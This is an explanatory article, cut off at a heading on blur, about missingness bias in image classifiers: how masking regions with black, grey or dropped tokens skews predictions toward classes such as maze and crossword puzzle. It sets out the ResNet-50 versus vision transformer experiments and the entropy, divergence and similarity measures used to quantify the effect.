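# Missingness bias in masked image classifiers: the experimental evidence

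## Masking parts of an image and measuring the bias it causes

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's outputs caused by how parts of the input were removed, rather than by the loss of their content. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. To find out which parts of a picture a classifier relies on, they cover some of it with black, grey or blurred pixels and watch how the output changes. This is called masking, and whatever replaces the hidden pixels is called the replacement value. The classifier processes the replacement pixels along with the rest of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which named the effect, found that convolutional networks, for years the standard type of image classifier, tend to label a photograph scattered with black squares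 as a maze or a crossword puzzle.

### From pixels to a predicted class

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and, by the count that Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues give in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), 1,281,167 training images. To a computer a colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The usual input measures 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

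$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 1, for example, become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities always add up to one, and ImageNet has no class for a picture with nothing recognisable in it. So the model assigns a label even to a completely black image, and when masking lowers the probability of the correct class, the total probability of the other classes rises by the same amount.

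A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of learned weights, over the image. At each position, it multiplies every pixel value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network with 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer, whose later convolutional layers did the same to the outputs of earlier ones. Leaving a pixel out of the sum gives the same total as setting it to zero, and zero is itself a colour. This is why Jain and colleagues say that one cannot leave a "hole" in the image for a convolutional network to ignore.

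A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position in the image. The later layers use self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens present and works with any number of them. A researcher can therefore delete a region's tokens before these layers and pass on the rest with their position codes intact. This method, called token dropping, needs no replacement value. It can only remove whole patches, so when a region crosses patch borders, Jain and colleagues drop the token of every patch that overlaps it, which removes slightly more than the region itself.

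### Comparing the output with and without a region

The reasoning behind masking is that of any experiment in which one takes a part away. If $x$ is the image, $x_{-R}$ the same image with region $R$ masked, and $p_c$ the probability of class $c$, then the difference

$$\Delta_R = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{-R})$$

is an estimate of how much the region contributed to the prediction. Take a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, an example from Jain and colleagues. Masking the owner shows whether the classifier needed a human in the picture to arrive at "dog", and masking the snout shows how much the snout mattered. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that a whole class of explanation methods rests on simulated removal of this kind, among them LIME, which masks many random sets of regions and fits a score to each region. Other researchers use masking to check whether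 a classifier depends on backgrounds, or to test explanation methods against one another. All of these uses assume that the replacement value contributes nothing of its own.

The natural candidate for a contribution of nothing is zero, but zero has two meanings here. Classifiers seldom receive raw pixel values. The documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50*, a ready-made version of the convolutional network ResNet-50 in a widely used software library, sets out the usual preparation for ImageNet. The software first rescales each colour value to lie between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a mean (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A black pixel, with 0 in every channel, comes out of this as

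$$\frac{0-0.485}{0.229} \approx -2.12, \qquad \frac{0-0.456}{0.224} \approx -2.04, \qquad \frac{0-0.406}{0.225} \approx -1.80.$$

After normalisation, white becomes about 2.25, 2.43 and 2.64 in the red, green and blue channels. The mean colour, a slightly warm grey of about 124, 116 and 104 on the 0 to 255 scale, becomes zero. Setting a region to zero therefore makes it black if done before normalisation and average grey if done afterwards. Masking with black pixels is called black-out, and masking with the average colour of the training images is called grey-out.

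The distinction weakens the usual case for black. Jain and colleagues trace the popularity of black pixels to a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. After normalisation, black is the lowest value a pixel can have, about two standard deviations below zero, so the rule of thumb, if it holds, favours grey, which is near zero. Grey is hardly neutral either, because a network adds constants (the "bias terms") at many points, so a zero input does not give a zero output. Each pixel in a flat grey square has an average value, but the square as a whole is unusual, since photographs contain few perfectly uniform squares with sharp edges. Mucsányi and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that detects grey boxes.

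This kind of objection applies to any fixed value, and to other data as well as images. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a medical model with blood sugar as an input. Zero is meant to represent "not measured", but the model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a reading of zero would be fatal.

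### From the grey square to "missingness bias"

Zeiler and Fergus popularised the simplest form of the method, moving a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the result as a heat map of the regions that matter, and mentions a 2014 variant in which Zhou and colleagues filled the square with random pixel values. One of the three photographs that Zeiler and Fergus show contains a Pomeranian and a ball. The network's label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face. They took the drop in probability as proof that the network locates the object and does not rely only on its surroundings. The Pomeranian picture does support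 them, since the new label fits something that was still visible. But they did not control for the effect of the square itself, and three pictures are too few to show how often a grey square produces a label that fits nothing in the scene.

Four years later Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave an explicit warning. They wanted to find the smallest region whose deletion makes the classifier lose the object, and had to settle what deletion means. They considered a constant colour, random noise and blur. In the case of a constant colour $\mu_0$, a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel $u$ gives the new image

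$$x'(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0,$$

so that $m(u)=1$ keeps the pixel and $m(u)=0$ replaces it. They then let an optimisation procedure search for the mask that lowered the score most. The masks it found often did not cover the object. In one picture the search put sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky and left alone the pole it was supposed to delete; in another it drew swirls along the rim of a cup. Constant colour and noise invited this more than blur, because they create sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi responded by forcing the masks to be smooth and by shifting them randomly during the search.

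Their evidence comes from masks that an optimiser had tuned against the network, and almost any network gives strange outputs for inputs found by such a search. It doesn't show whether an ordinary mask, chosen without looking at the network, has the same effect. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) nevertheless credits two earlier papers, published in the same year by Fong and Vedaldi and by Dabkowski and Gal, with raising the general concern that a fall in performance after masking might reflect either the importance of the masked pixels or the strangeness of the masked image. After those two papers, Sturmfels and colleagues discussed at length what it could mean for a feature to be "missing" from an image, and called this missingness.

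Jain and colleagues measured the bias systematically on 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. They removed patches step by step and compared a ResNet-50 under black-out with a small vision transformer under token dropping. By missingness bias they mean that the model makes errors based on the "missing" regions instead of the features that remain, and that the masked image is out-of-distribution, or unlike the data on which the model was trained. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) defines it more broadly as a systematic distortion that arises when a model receives such inputs, and applies the term to text and tables as well as images. Both definitions imply more than a loss of accuracy, since a model that responded to masking by guessing evenly among all classes would lose accuracy without favouring any class. Bias in the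 narrower sense means that the errors favour particular classes, and detecting this requires measures other than accuracy.

### Measures of skew and of change

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class of a clean image $x$, and $f(x')$ the predicted class of its masked version $x'$. Over a test set of $N$ images, the share of clean images that receive class $k$ is $p_k$, and the share of masked images that receive it is $q_k$:

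$$p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=k], \qquad q_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=k].$$

(The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. From here on $p_k$ is a share of images, no longer a softmax probability.) Class entropy, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, define it, is the entropy of these shares:

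$$H(q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln q_k.$$

The entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero if every image gets the same label and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if the labels are spread evenly over the $K$ classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the maximum is 6.91. The entropy describes the labels across a whole test set, not the model's confidence about any one image. A model that labels every image "maze" scores zero whether its confidence is high or low.

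Sridhar and colleagues instead measure how far the masked shares have moved away from the clean ones, by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The bias measure is zero if masking leaves each class's share of the predictions unchanged, and it grows as more masked images are assigned to classes that were rare before. For example, a classifier with four classes might assign a quarter of the clean images to each, but after masking put 70% in class A and 10% in each of the others.

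| Class | Clean share $p_k$ | Masked share $q_k$ | $-q_k \ln q_k$ | $q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.721 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.230 | −0.092 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.230 | −0.092 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.230 | −0.092 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.940 | 0.446 |

Class entropy falls from $\ln 4 = 1.386$ to 0.940 nats, and the divergence is 0.446, exactly the amount by which the entropy fell. This is no accident of the numbers. Splitting the logarithm gives

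$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \ln q_k - \sum_k q_k \ln p_k,$$

and if every $p_k$ equals $1/K$, the second sum is $-\ln K$, because the $q_k$ add up to one. What remains is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \ln K - H(q).$$

When the clean predictions on a test set are spread evenly across classes, the entropy and the divergence therefore contain the same information. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images in each class, so a good classifier's clean predictions are roughly even too. This is why the entropy curves of Jain and colleagues and the divergences of Sridhar and colleagues can look like measurements of the same thing. Sridhar and colleagues attribute their measure to the earlier paper.

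Class entropy and the divergence can disagree when the data are uneven. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the clean images in a medical test set "healthy" and 10% "tumour", and masking changes this to an even split. Class entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, which looks like an improvement, while the divergence is 0.511, which reflects a large shift toward "tumour". The divergence is the safer choice for such data, but it has two drawbacks. It is not symmetric, so swapping the clean and masked shares in the four-class example changes it from 0.446 to 0.430. It also becomes infinite if any masked images fall into a class that the model never predicted for a clean one. This can easily happen with 1,000 classes and only ten images per class, unless the experimenter adds a small amount to every count.

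Neither measure follows individual images. If masking turned half the cats into dogs and an equal number of dogs into cats, the shares would not move at all. The unchanged-prediction rate catches this:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=f(x)].$$

In the four-class example, class A grew by 45 percentage points, so at least 45% of the images must have changed their label and $U$ can be at most 0.55. It could also be zero, since we can't tell from the shares which images changed class. The rate compares the model's predictions before and after masking without using the true label, so a wrong prediction that stays the same counts as unchanged. This suits the study of explanations, which are meant to explain the model's actual prediction, right or wrong.

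A changed label may still be a sensible one. If someone covers half of a flatworm, "sea slug" is a better answer than "jigsaw puzzle", and a measure that only counts changes treats them alike. Researchers grade such changes with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific and from which ImageNet takes its classes. A similarity function $s(a,b)$ gives 1 for identical classes and smaller values for classes further apart in the hierarchy. One common choice is $s(a,b) = 1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the number of steps on the shortest path between the two nouns; others take into account how deep in the hierarchy the nouns lie, and give different numbers. Jain and colleagues average the similarity between the old and the new prediction over the set $C$ of images whose prediction changed, while Balasubramanian and Feizi compare the masked prediction with the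 true label $y$:

$$W_{\text{change}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} s\big(f(x), f(x')\big), \qquad W_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} s\big(y, f(x')\big).$$

The difference matters when comparing their results. Seldom changing its prediction does not improve a model's score on $W_{\text{change}}$, which is computed only from the failures, but it does improve the score on $W_{\text{true}}$ as long as the predictions were right to begin with.

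All of these quantities depend on how much of the image is masked, so papers usually plot them as curves. Balasubramanian and Feizi summarize a curve by the area under it, $\int_0^1 M(t)\,dt$, where $t$ is the masked fraction of the image and $M$ is the measure. A higher value means a slower decline. The area is at most 1 for accuracy and at most 6.91 for class entropy on ImageNet. It does not show whether the decline came early or late.

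### Lost content and added pattern

Masking a region removes its content and adds a new pattern, so a drop in accuracy reflects both changes. Balasubramanian and Feizi divide the added pattern into the mask's colour and its shape. The shape can make the drop smaller. For example, a black cut-out in the outline of a pair of sunglasses may help the classifier predict "sunglasses", so accuracy falls less than it would from the lost content alone.

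Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a drop in accuracy on masked images can greatly overstate how much useful information the masking removed. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. But new networks of the same design, trained from scratch on images masked this way, reached 63.53%. The masked images therefore still contained most of the information a classifier needs, which the original network had failed to use.

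Subtracting the accuracies does not reliably split the 76-point loss into 13 points from missing information and 63 from the mask, because the retrained network may have learned to use cues that the original never used. Its 63.53% accuracy indicates how much information about the class survives the masking, but not how much of the evidence used by the original network survives.

An artificial dataset in the same paper illustrates the distinction. Each example consists of 16 numbers, all of which contain a shared noise term, but only 4 depend on the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed the 12 irrelevant numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if those numbers had been important, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the numbers were gone and removal reached the 4 informative ones. They conclude that a test without retraining would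 give a good score to the worst possible ranking of the inputs. The formula behind the data allows another reading, in which the original model did depend on the 12 numbers, even though a retrained model can do without them. Because they record the shared noise, a fitted linear model will give them weight in order to subtract that noise from the other 4. Sturmfels and colleagues make a similar point about duplicate inputs. A model may use only one of the two, and retraining without that input will hide this because the new model uses the copy instead.

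No single experiment separates the two effects cleanly, and researchers rely on several partial controls.

- Removing unimportant regions first: if the label flips while the object is still in full view, lost evidence is an unlikely cause, and the ResNet-50 of Jain and colleagues did flip quickly in this test. Their ranking of regions came from a saliency map, however, which they themselves call a rough heuristic.
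- Retraining on masked images: a network that has met the mask throughout training should no longer find it strange, so the gap between it and the original indicates the effect of the mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts this among the more defensible tests, but notes that every point on the curve costs a full training run.
- Token dropping: with no replacement value there is no colour to mislead the model, and comparing black-out with token dropping in the same vision transformer holds the network constant, which a comparison between a transformer and a ResNet does not.
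- Rearranged masks: Balasubramanian and Feizi cut an object-shaped mask into four quarters and move each to the opposite corner, which preserves the colour and the masked area but destroys the outline. The move usually uncovers part of the object as well, so they compare the resulting change in accuracy across masking methods and do not read it as a measure of shape on its own.

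## The classes that masked images are pushed toward

In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues tested what kinds of mistakes two image classifiers make as parts of a picture are removed. They blacked out patches for a ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The two networks are similar in size, with 26 million and 22 million learned weights. The 10,000 test images were every fifth image in ImageNet's validation set. Jain and colleagues trained both networks with only basic augmentation (random changes to the training images), using crops and horizontal flips. They left out stronger methods, some of which cover or cut out parts of the training images, so neither network was trained on anything like a masked image.

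Jain and colleagues removed the patches in three orders: at random, most salient first, and least salient first. Removing the most salient patches first tends to delete the object and leave the background, and removing the least salient first does the opposite. They published the results mostly as curves, so few exact values are available.

### A few classes absorb the predictions

The test set has about ten images per class, so an accurate classifier assigns each label to roughly ten clean images, or 0.1% of the total. When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches, the ResNet-50's predictions fell mostly into a small number of classes, most often maze, followed by crossword puzzle and carton. Given the same visible patches, ViT-S spread its predictions almost evenly over the thousand classes. The table gives some of the most frequent predictions when half of the patches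 are removed in each order.

| Order of removal | ResNet-50, black-out | ViT-S, token dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Random | maze, crossword puzzle, carton, toilet tissue, jigsaw puzzle, envelope | pot, photocopier, lakeside, grocery store, chocolate sauce |
| Most salient first | carton, jigsaw puzzle, barn, traffic light, cliff dwelling, castle | pot, web site, sliding door, picket fence, alp |
| Least salient first | carton, jigsaw puzzle, maze, paper towel, traffic light, toilet tissue | Chihuahua, golden retriever, beaver, water bottle, crate |

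The classes listed for the ResNet-50 account for a large share of its predictions on the test set, while those listed for ViT-S are only the most frequent in a nearly flat distribution. Even a program that assigned 10,000 labels at random would give its most frequent class about 20 images, twice the even share, so labels like "pot" or "photocopier" may need little explanation. Some of the ViT-S labels do make sense, though. The model tends to predict scenery such as alp, coral reef and sandbar when the salient patches are removed, and animals when the background is removed.

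The ResNet-50's class entropy fell steeply in all three orders, so masking does not merely spread its predictions evenly across the classes.

However, a skewed distribution can have causes other than the black squares. A classifier with no useful evidence may rate the thousand classes almost equally, but it still predicts the one with the highest probability. If it has a tiny built-in preference for "carton", it will label every such image a carton. At the far end of the curves, where every patch has been removed, a single label is inevitable. All 10,000 images are then the same black square, so the network gives them the same label and the class entropy is zero. The transformer also gives them all one label, because it no longer receives any part of the image.

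This explanation is much weaker halfway along the curve. ViT-S could still distinguish the images using the remaining patches, so those patches still contained useful evidence. The classes that the ResNet-50 favoured also mostly look like the mask, whereas an arbitrary preference could have fallen on any class, such as goldfish or trombone.

### One flatworm, three wrong labels

Jain and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a flatworm, which both networks classify correctly when nothing is covered. They removed 75 of the 196 patches, or 38% of the picture. The ResNet-50 predicts "crossword puzzle" when random patches are blacked out and "cliff dwelling" when the most salient ones are. It predicts "jigsaw puzzle" when the least salient patches are blacked out, although most of the worm should still be visible. ViT-S predicts "flatworm" when random or least salient patches are removed.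 When the most salient patches are removed, it predicts "sea slug", a sensible label for a soft-bodied sea animal with its most distinctive parts missing.

Jain and colleagues give four more examples, all with 75 patches removed.

| True class | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, least salient removed | ResNet-50, most salient removed | ViT-S under the same three removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatworm | crossword puzzle | jigsaw puzzle | cliff dwelling | flatworm, flatworm, sea slug |
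| Daddy longlegs | crossword puzzle | chainlink fence | hook | daddy longlegs each time |
| Schooner | crossword puzzle | wing | jigsaw puzzle | catamaran each time |
| Volcano | maze | church | envelope | volcano each time |
| Buckeye | maze | maze | scoreboard | buckeye, buckeye, colobus monkey |

The clearest evidence is in the column for random removal, where the ResNet-50 sorts all five photographs into two classes even though they have almost nothing in common except the style of the mask. Masks that follow the saliency map differ more from picture to picture, and the labels vary more too.

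These labels make sense when one looks at the masked picture as a whole. Patches sit on a 14 by 14 grid, and blacking out a random selection of them leaves equal black squares scattered over a lighter field, much like a newspaper crossword, which is commonly 15 by 15. Where black squares touch, they form thick bars with right-angled corners, like the walls of a maze. Crossword puzzles and mazes are both ImageNet classes, so the network learned during training to treat such patterns as strong evidence for them. Its training images did not include other objects, such as flatworms, covered by a grid of black squares, so it treats the mask as evidence for these classes too. Jain and colleagues call "crossword puzzle" a "not totally unreasonable" prediction for the randomly masked flatworm.

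The explanation works less well for other classes on the list. A window screen or a picket fence has a regular pattern of dark gaps, and a cliff dwelling has dark openings in a pale rock face, but toilet tissue has little obvious resemblance to a photograph with black squares. Mucsányi and colleagues retell the flatworm example and caution that it is hard to say exactly what is happening, or which textures confuse which architecture. They add that a mask can help by hiding a distracting part of the image. The visible content may also contribute as much as the mask to some of the ResNet-50's errors. For example, a white sail with its surroundings blacked out could look like an aeroplane wing.

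The transformer does well on these five images but makes some mistakes. It misclassified the schooner before any masking and kept the same wrong label afterward, which the unchanged-prediction rate counts as a success. It also labeled a buckeye, the shiny brown seed of a tree, "colobus monkey", which is a strange label even with the most salient patches removed. Jain and colleagues chose these images as illustrations, and the curves over all 10,000 images are better evidence of how often each outcome occurs.

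### How soon the label changes, and how far it moves

Jain and colleagues also plotted how often a model's prediction stays the same as patches are removed from an image. For the ResNet-50, this rate falls quickly when patches are removed in random order. It also falls quickly when the least salient patches are removed first, and lost content is a less likely cause of that fall. For ViT-S, the prediction stays the same for most images even when large parts are missing.

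A switch between two of ImageNet's more than a hundred dog breeds would be a small mistake. To find out whether the flips were of this kind, Jain and colleagues compared the old and new predictions in WordNet. They used the Wu–Palmer similarity, which depends on how deep in the hierarchy the two nouns $a$ and $b$ lie, and how deep their closest shared ancestor $c$ lies:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}.$$

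With made-up depths, two terriers at level 14 that share the ancestor "terrier" at level 13 score 26/28, or 0.93. A terrier at level 14 and a maze at level 8, whose closest shared ancestor is "physical object" at level 3, score 6/22, or 0.27. Once 49 patches, a quarter of the picture, were masked, the ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones by this measure, while the transformer's remained related.

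Drift on this scale shows that the flips were not mostly between closely related classes. It also affects methods such as LIME, which rely on predictions for randomly masked images. If masking a quarter of an image is enough to change the prediction from terrier to maze, many of the predictions LIME collects carry little information about the terrier.

The Wu–Palmer scale is easy to misread, because unrelated nouns do not score zero. Nearly everything in ImageNet is a physical object and shares at least that much ancestry. Results from Balasubramanian and Feizi give an idea of how high the floor is, although their WordNet measure may differ in detail and compares each prediction with the true class. For a ResNet-50 with randomly placed black patches, averaged over all masked fractions, they report an accuracy of 0.181 and a similarity of 0.571. Correct predictions score 1, so the incorrect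 ones must average

$$\frac{0.571-0.181}{1-0.181} \approx 0.48.$$

When the least salient patches are removed first, the same calculation gives 0.53. The average distance of wrong predictions is therefore nearly the same in both cases, even though random masking produces far more of them. The similarity score seems to distinguish bad errors from mild ones only crudely, and the list of favoured classes is more informative.

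### The same saliency map for both networks

Jain and colleagues ranked the patches by computing a saliency map with one standard ResNet-50 and averaging it within each patch. They used this ranking for every model in the study, including the transformers. Every model therefore loses the same patches in the same order, so differences between models can't come from removing different content.

The ranking shows which patches matter to a ResNet-50, but a transformer may rely on different ones. Removing the "most salient" patches first takes away what the ResNet-50 relies on most and may leave some of what ViT-S needs, so this comparison favours the transformer. Removing the "least salient" first keeps the regions that matter most to the ResNet-50 and may remove some that matter to ViT-S. The transformer still kept its predictions for longer, which makes this the more convincing of the two comparisons.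 Random order uses no ranking and favours neither network.

The map may also rank patches incorrectly, even for the ResNet-50. If some of the patches ranked as unimportant did matter, removing them would change predictions even if the black fill itself had no effect. As a check, Balasubramanian and Feizi ran a similar test on a ResNet-50 with importance maps from a different source, the published collection Salient ImageNet. They report results for black 16 by 16 patches as areas under the masking curve, which amount to averages over all masked fractions from none to the whole image.

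| Order of removal | Predictions unchanged | Accuracy | Class entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.193 | 0.181 | 2.574 |
| Most salient first | 0.359 | 0.340 | 4.570 |
| Least salient first | 0.608 | 0.582 | 5.406 |

An entropy of $H$ nats is equivalent to $e^H$ equally frequent classes, so the three rows correspond to about 13, 97 and 223 classes. The highest entropy in Balasubramanian and Feizi's tables, for any network or method, is 5.90, or about 365 classes.

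Removing patches at random leaves 19% of predictions unchanged on average, compared with 36% when the most salient patches are removed first. If lost content were the main cause of the errors, removing the most salient patches first would do the most damage. Balasubramanian and Feizi call the result surprising and explain it by the shape of the mask. The most salient patches tend to lie next to each other, so blacking them out makes one connected blot, while random removal makes scattered black squares like those in a crossword. The lists of favoured classes fit this explanation, since maze ranks first only under random removal and carton ranks first in both saliency orders. This result is probably the strongest evidence that the pattern matters in its own right, because the mask that hides less of the object causes more errors.

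In the last row of the table, where the least salient patches were removed first, the ResNet-50 kept 61% of its predictions on average. No classifier could score 100% here, because the mask eventually covers the object too. If the object filled the last quarter of the patches removed, a classifier that was undisturbed by the mask and changed its label as soon as the object began to disappear would score 75%. Black patches in the background therefore do seem to flip some predictions, but by these figures the effect is much smaller than under random masking. Jain and colleagues describe a stronger effect, writing that the network's predictions flip rapidly even when unrelated patches are removed.

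In all of these comparisons, the architecture and the removal method change together. Jain and colleagues also tested a ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It did much better than the ResNet-50, but not as well as the ViT-S with dropped tokens. They report similar conclusions for other colours, patch sizes and convolutional networks, and a much smaller effect in a ResNet-50 retrained on masked images.

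### People removed from photographs, and ten small classes

Masking ImageNet pictures with scattered squares is an unusual case because several ImageNet classes look like the mask. Jain and colleagues also tested two datasets that have no such classes.

MS-COCO is a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects from 80 categories. The task here was tagging: the network gives every category its own score and reports all those above a threshold, so one picture can contain a dog, a car and a frisbee. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S for this task and took the 21,634 validation images that contain people. They then removed the people, by black-out for the ResNet-50 and by token dropping for ViT-S. Where a person's box overlapped the box of some other object, they tried to leave the other object visible. Finally they compared the set $A$ of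 non-person objects that the network reported before the removal with the set $B$ that it reported afterwards, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If the network first predicts a dog, a car and a frisbee, and afterwards a dog, a car and a suitcase, the two sets share two of four objects, so the similarity is 0.5. Jain and colleagues averaged the similarity over all the images and repeated this for a range of thresholds. The transformer's list of other objects stayed more consistent than the ResNet-50's.

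Unlike the ImageNet experiment, this test can show changes in the other labels that the output format does not force. An ImageNet classifier has to choose exactly one class, but a tagging network could drop "person" and leave every other tag alone. The masks were also realistic, since a researcher might want to remove a person to see whether a model depends on people.

On the other hand, a person is legitimate evidence about other objects. Someone in tennis clothes with a raised arm makes a racket more likely, so a network that drops "tennis racket" once the player is masked may be reacting to the lost context rather than to the black box. Both networks lost the same context, but the ResNet-50 may have relied on it more. The Jaccard similarity can't distinguish a reaction to lost context from a reaction to the box. It also counts lost and new tags alike, although a new tag would be much better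 evidence of bias.

The other dataset, CIFAR-10, has only ten classes, all animals or vehicles. Jain and colleagues enlarged its images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224, so a patch of 16 by 16 covers little more than two original pixels in each direction. They started from the ImageNet versions of both networks, trained them further on CIFAR-10, and then removed random patches from the images. Again, the ResNet-50 changed its predictions sooner than ViT-S.

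CIFAR-10 has no maze or crossword class, so masking can disrupt the ResNet-50's predictions even without a class that resembles the mask. But for this dataset, Jain and colleagues report only the share of predictions that stay the same after masking. That rate shows that the ResNet-50 is less stable, but not whether its errors favour one of the ten classes. With random removal, some of the changes must also come from lost content. The network may also have kept associations with black grids that it learned from ImageNet.

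### Few later repetitions

Balasubramanian and Feizi's 2022 test is still the closest thing to an independent replication. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly take the effect as established. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows eight more ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classifies correctly until some patches are masked, while vision transformers still classify them correctly when the corresponding tokens are dropped. With patches masked, the ResNet-50 classifies a brambling (a small bird) as a crossword puzzle, a panda as a soccer ball, a corgi as a doormat, a hen as a spotlight, and an African gray parrot as a quill.

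Only one of these eight labels comes from the puzzle family. A soccer ball has black and white patches like a panda's, and a quill is a feather, so several errors seem to reflect both the mask and the remaining content. The examples illustrate how the two kinds of network differ, but they can't show how common the difference is, because each is a case where the transformers succeeded and the ResNet-50 failed.

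In 2026, Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias itself on new data, including brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue. They found that masking these images changes how often classifiers predict each class. Medical datasets like these have only a few classes, and none of them represents a grid.

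## How mask colour, size, arrangement and shape change the bias

A mask of scattered black squares could mislead a classifier through its unusual colour, the size of the squares or their arrangement. If a mask is cut to fit an object, its outline can also reveal the object's shape. To find out which of these properties matter, researchers have kept the network fixed, usually a ResNet-50, and changed the mask.

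### Black, grey and random colours

Jain and colleagues tried three alternatives to black masks: the average colour of the dataset, one random colour for each image, and a random colour for each pixel. The results, again published only as curves, closely resembled those for black, which suggests that the bias does not come only from the colour black.

When Balasubramanian and Feizi masked random 16 by 16 patches, the area under the masking curve for accuracy was 0.181 with black masks and 0.240 with grey masks. For class entropy, the areas were 2.574 and 3.289 nats, equivalent to about 13 and 27 equally frequent classes. Grey also gave higher accuracy and entropy in the eight other combinations of region type and removal order they tested.

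These areas are useful for comparing masks, but they are not accuracies at any particular level of masking. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, report enough points to show the shape of such a curve. Their ResNet-50 classified 96.7% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures correctly before masking. Setting random 16 by 16 patches to zero reduced its accuracy to 75.3% with a tenth of the patches masked, 39.9% with a fifth, 17.9% with three tenths and 2.4% with half. The area under this curve is about 0.19, and almost three quarters of it lies between no masking and a fifth of the patches masked. An area of 0.181 is therefore compatible with near-total failure at half masking. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, found an accuracy of 0.1% at half masking on the full validation set,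 no better than guessing.

Grey probably does less harm than black because it differs less from its surroundings. After normalisation, the pixels of ImageNet photographs have a mean of about 0 and a variance of about 1 in each colour channel. The average squared difference between such a pixel $x$ and a fixed replacement value $c$ is then

$$E\big[(x-c)^2\big] = 1 + c^2.$$

For grey, $c$ is 0 and the result is 1. For black, $c$ is about −2 and the result is about 5. For a colour drawn at random from the full range, the result is about 2.7.

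Contrast explains only part of the damage, however. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment, the accuracy area for the same patches rises to 0.577 with layer masking, which carries the mask through the network so that only the visible regions affect the output. Switching from black to grey raises the area by 0.059, about 15% of the 0.396 gap between black masking and layer masking.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that an average-grey mask hardly changes pixels that were already close to the average, so it may fail to hide them. Black masks have the same problem with dark objects.

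*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) chooses a fill separately for each image. The method hides the patches that show a concept, such as "smiling", and measures how much the prediction changes. It tries seven fills on each image, including zero, white, the mean colour, blur and a shift in hue. It then uses a separate model, which represents images and text as vectors, to select the fill that moves the image's vector most nearly along the direction of the concept. This tests whether the concept has gone, but not whether the fill is neutral for the classifier under study. The method also averages its scores over images that may have different fills, and so different biases.

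### What blur leaves in the picture

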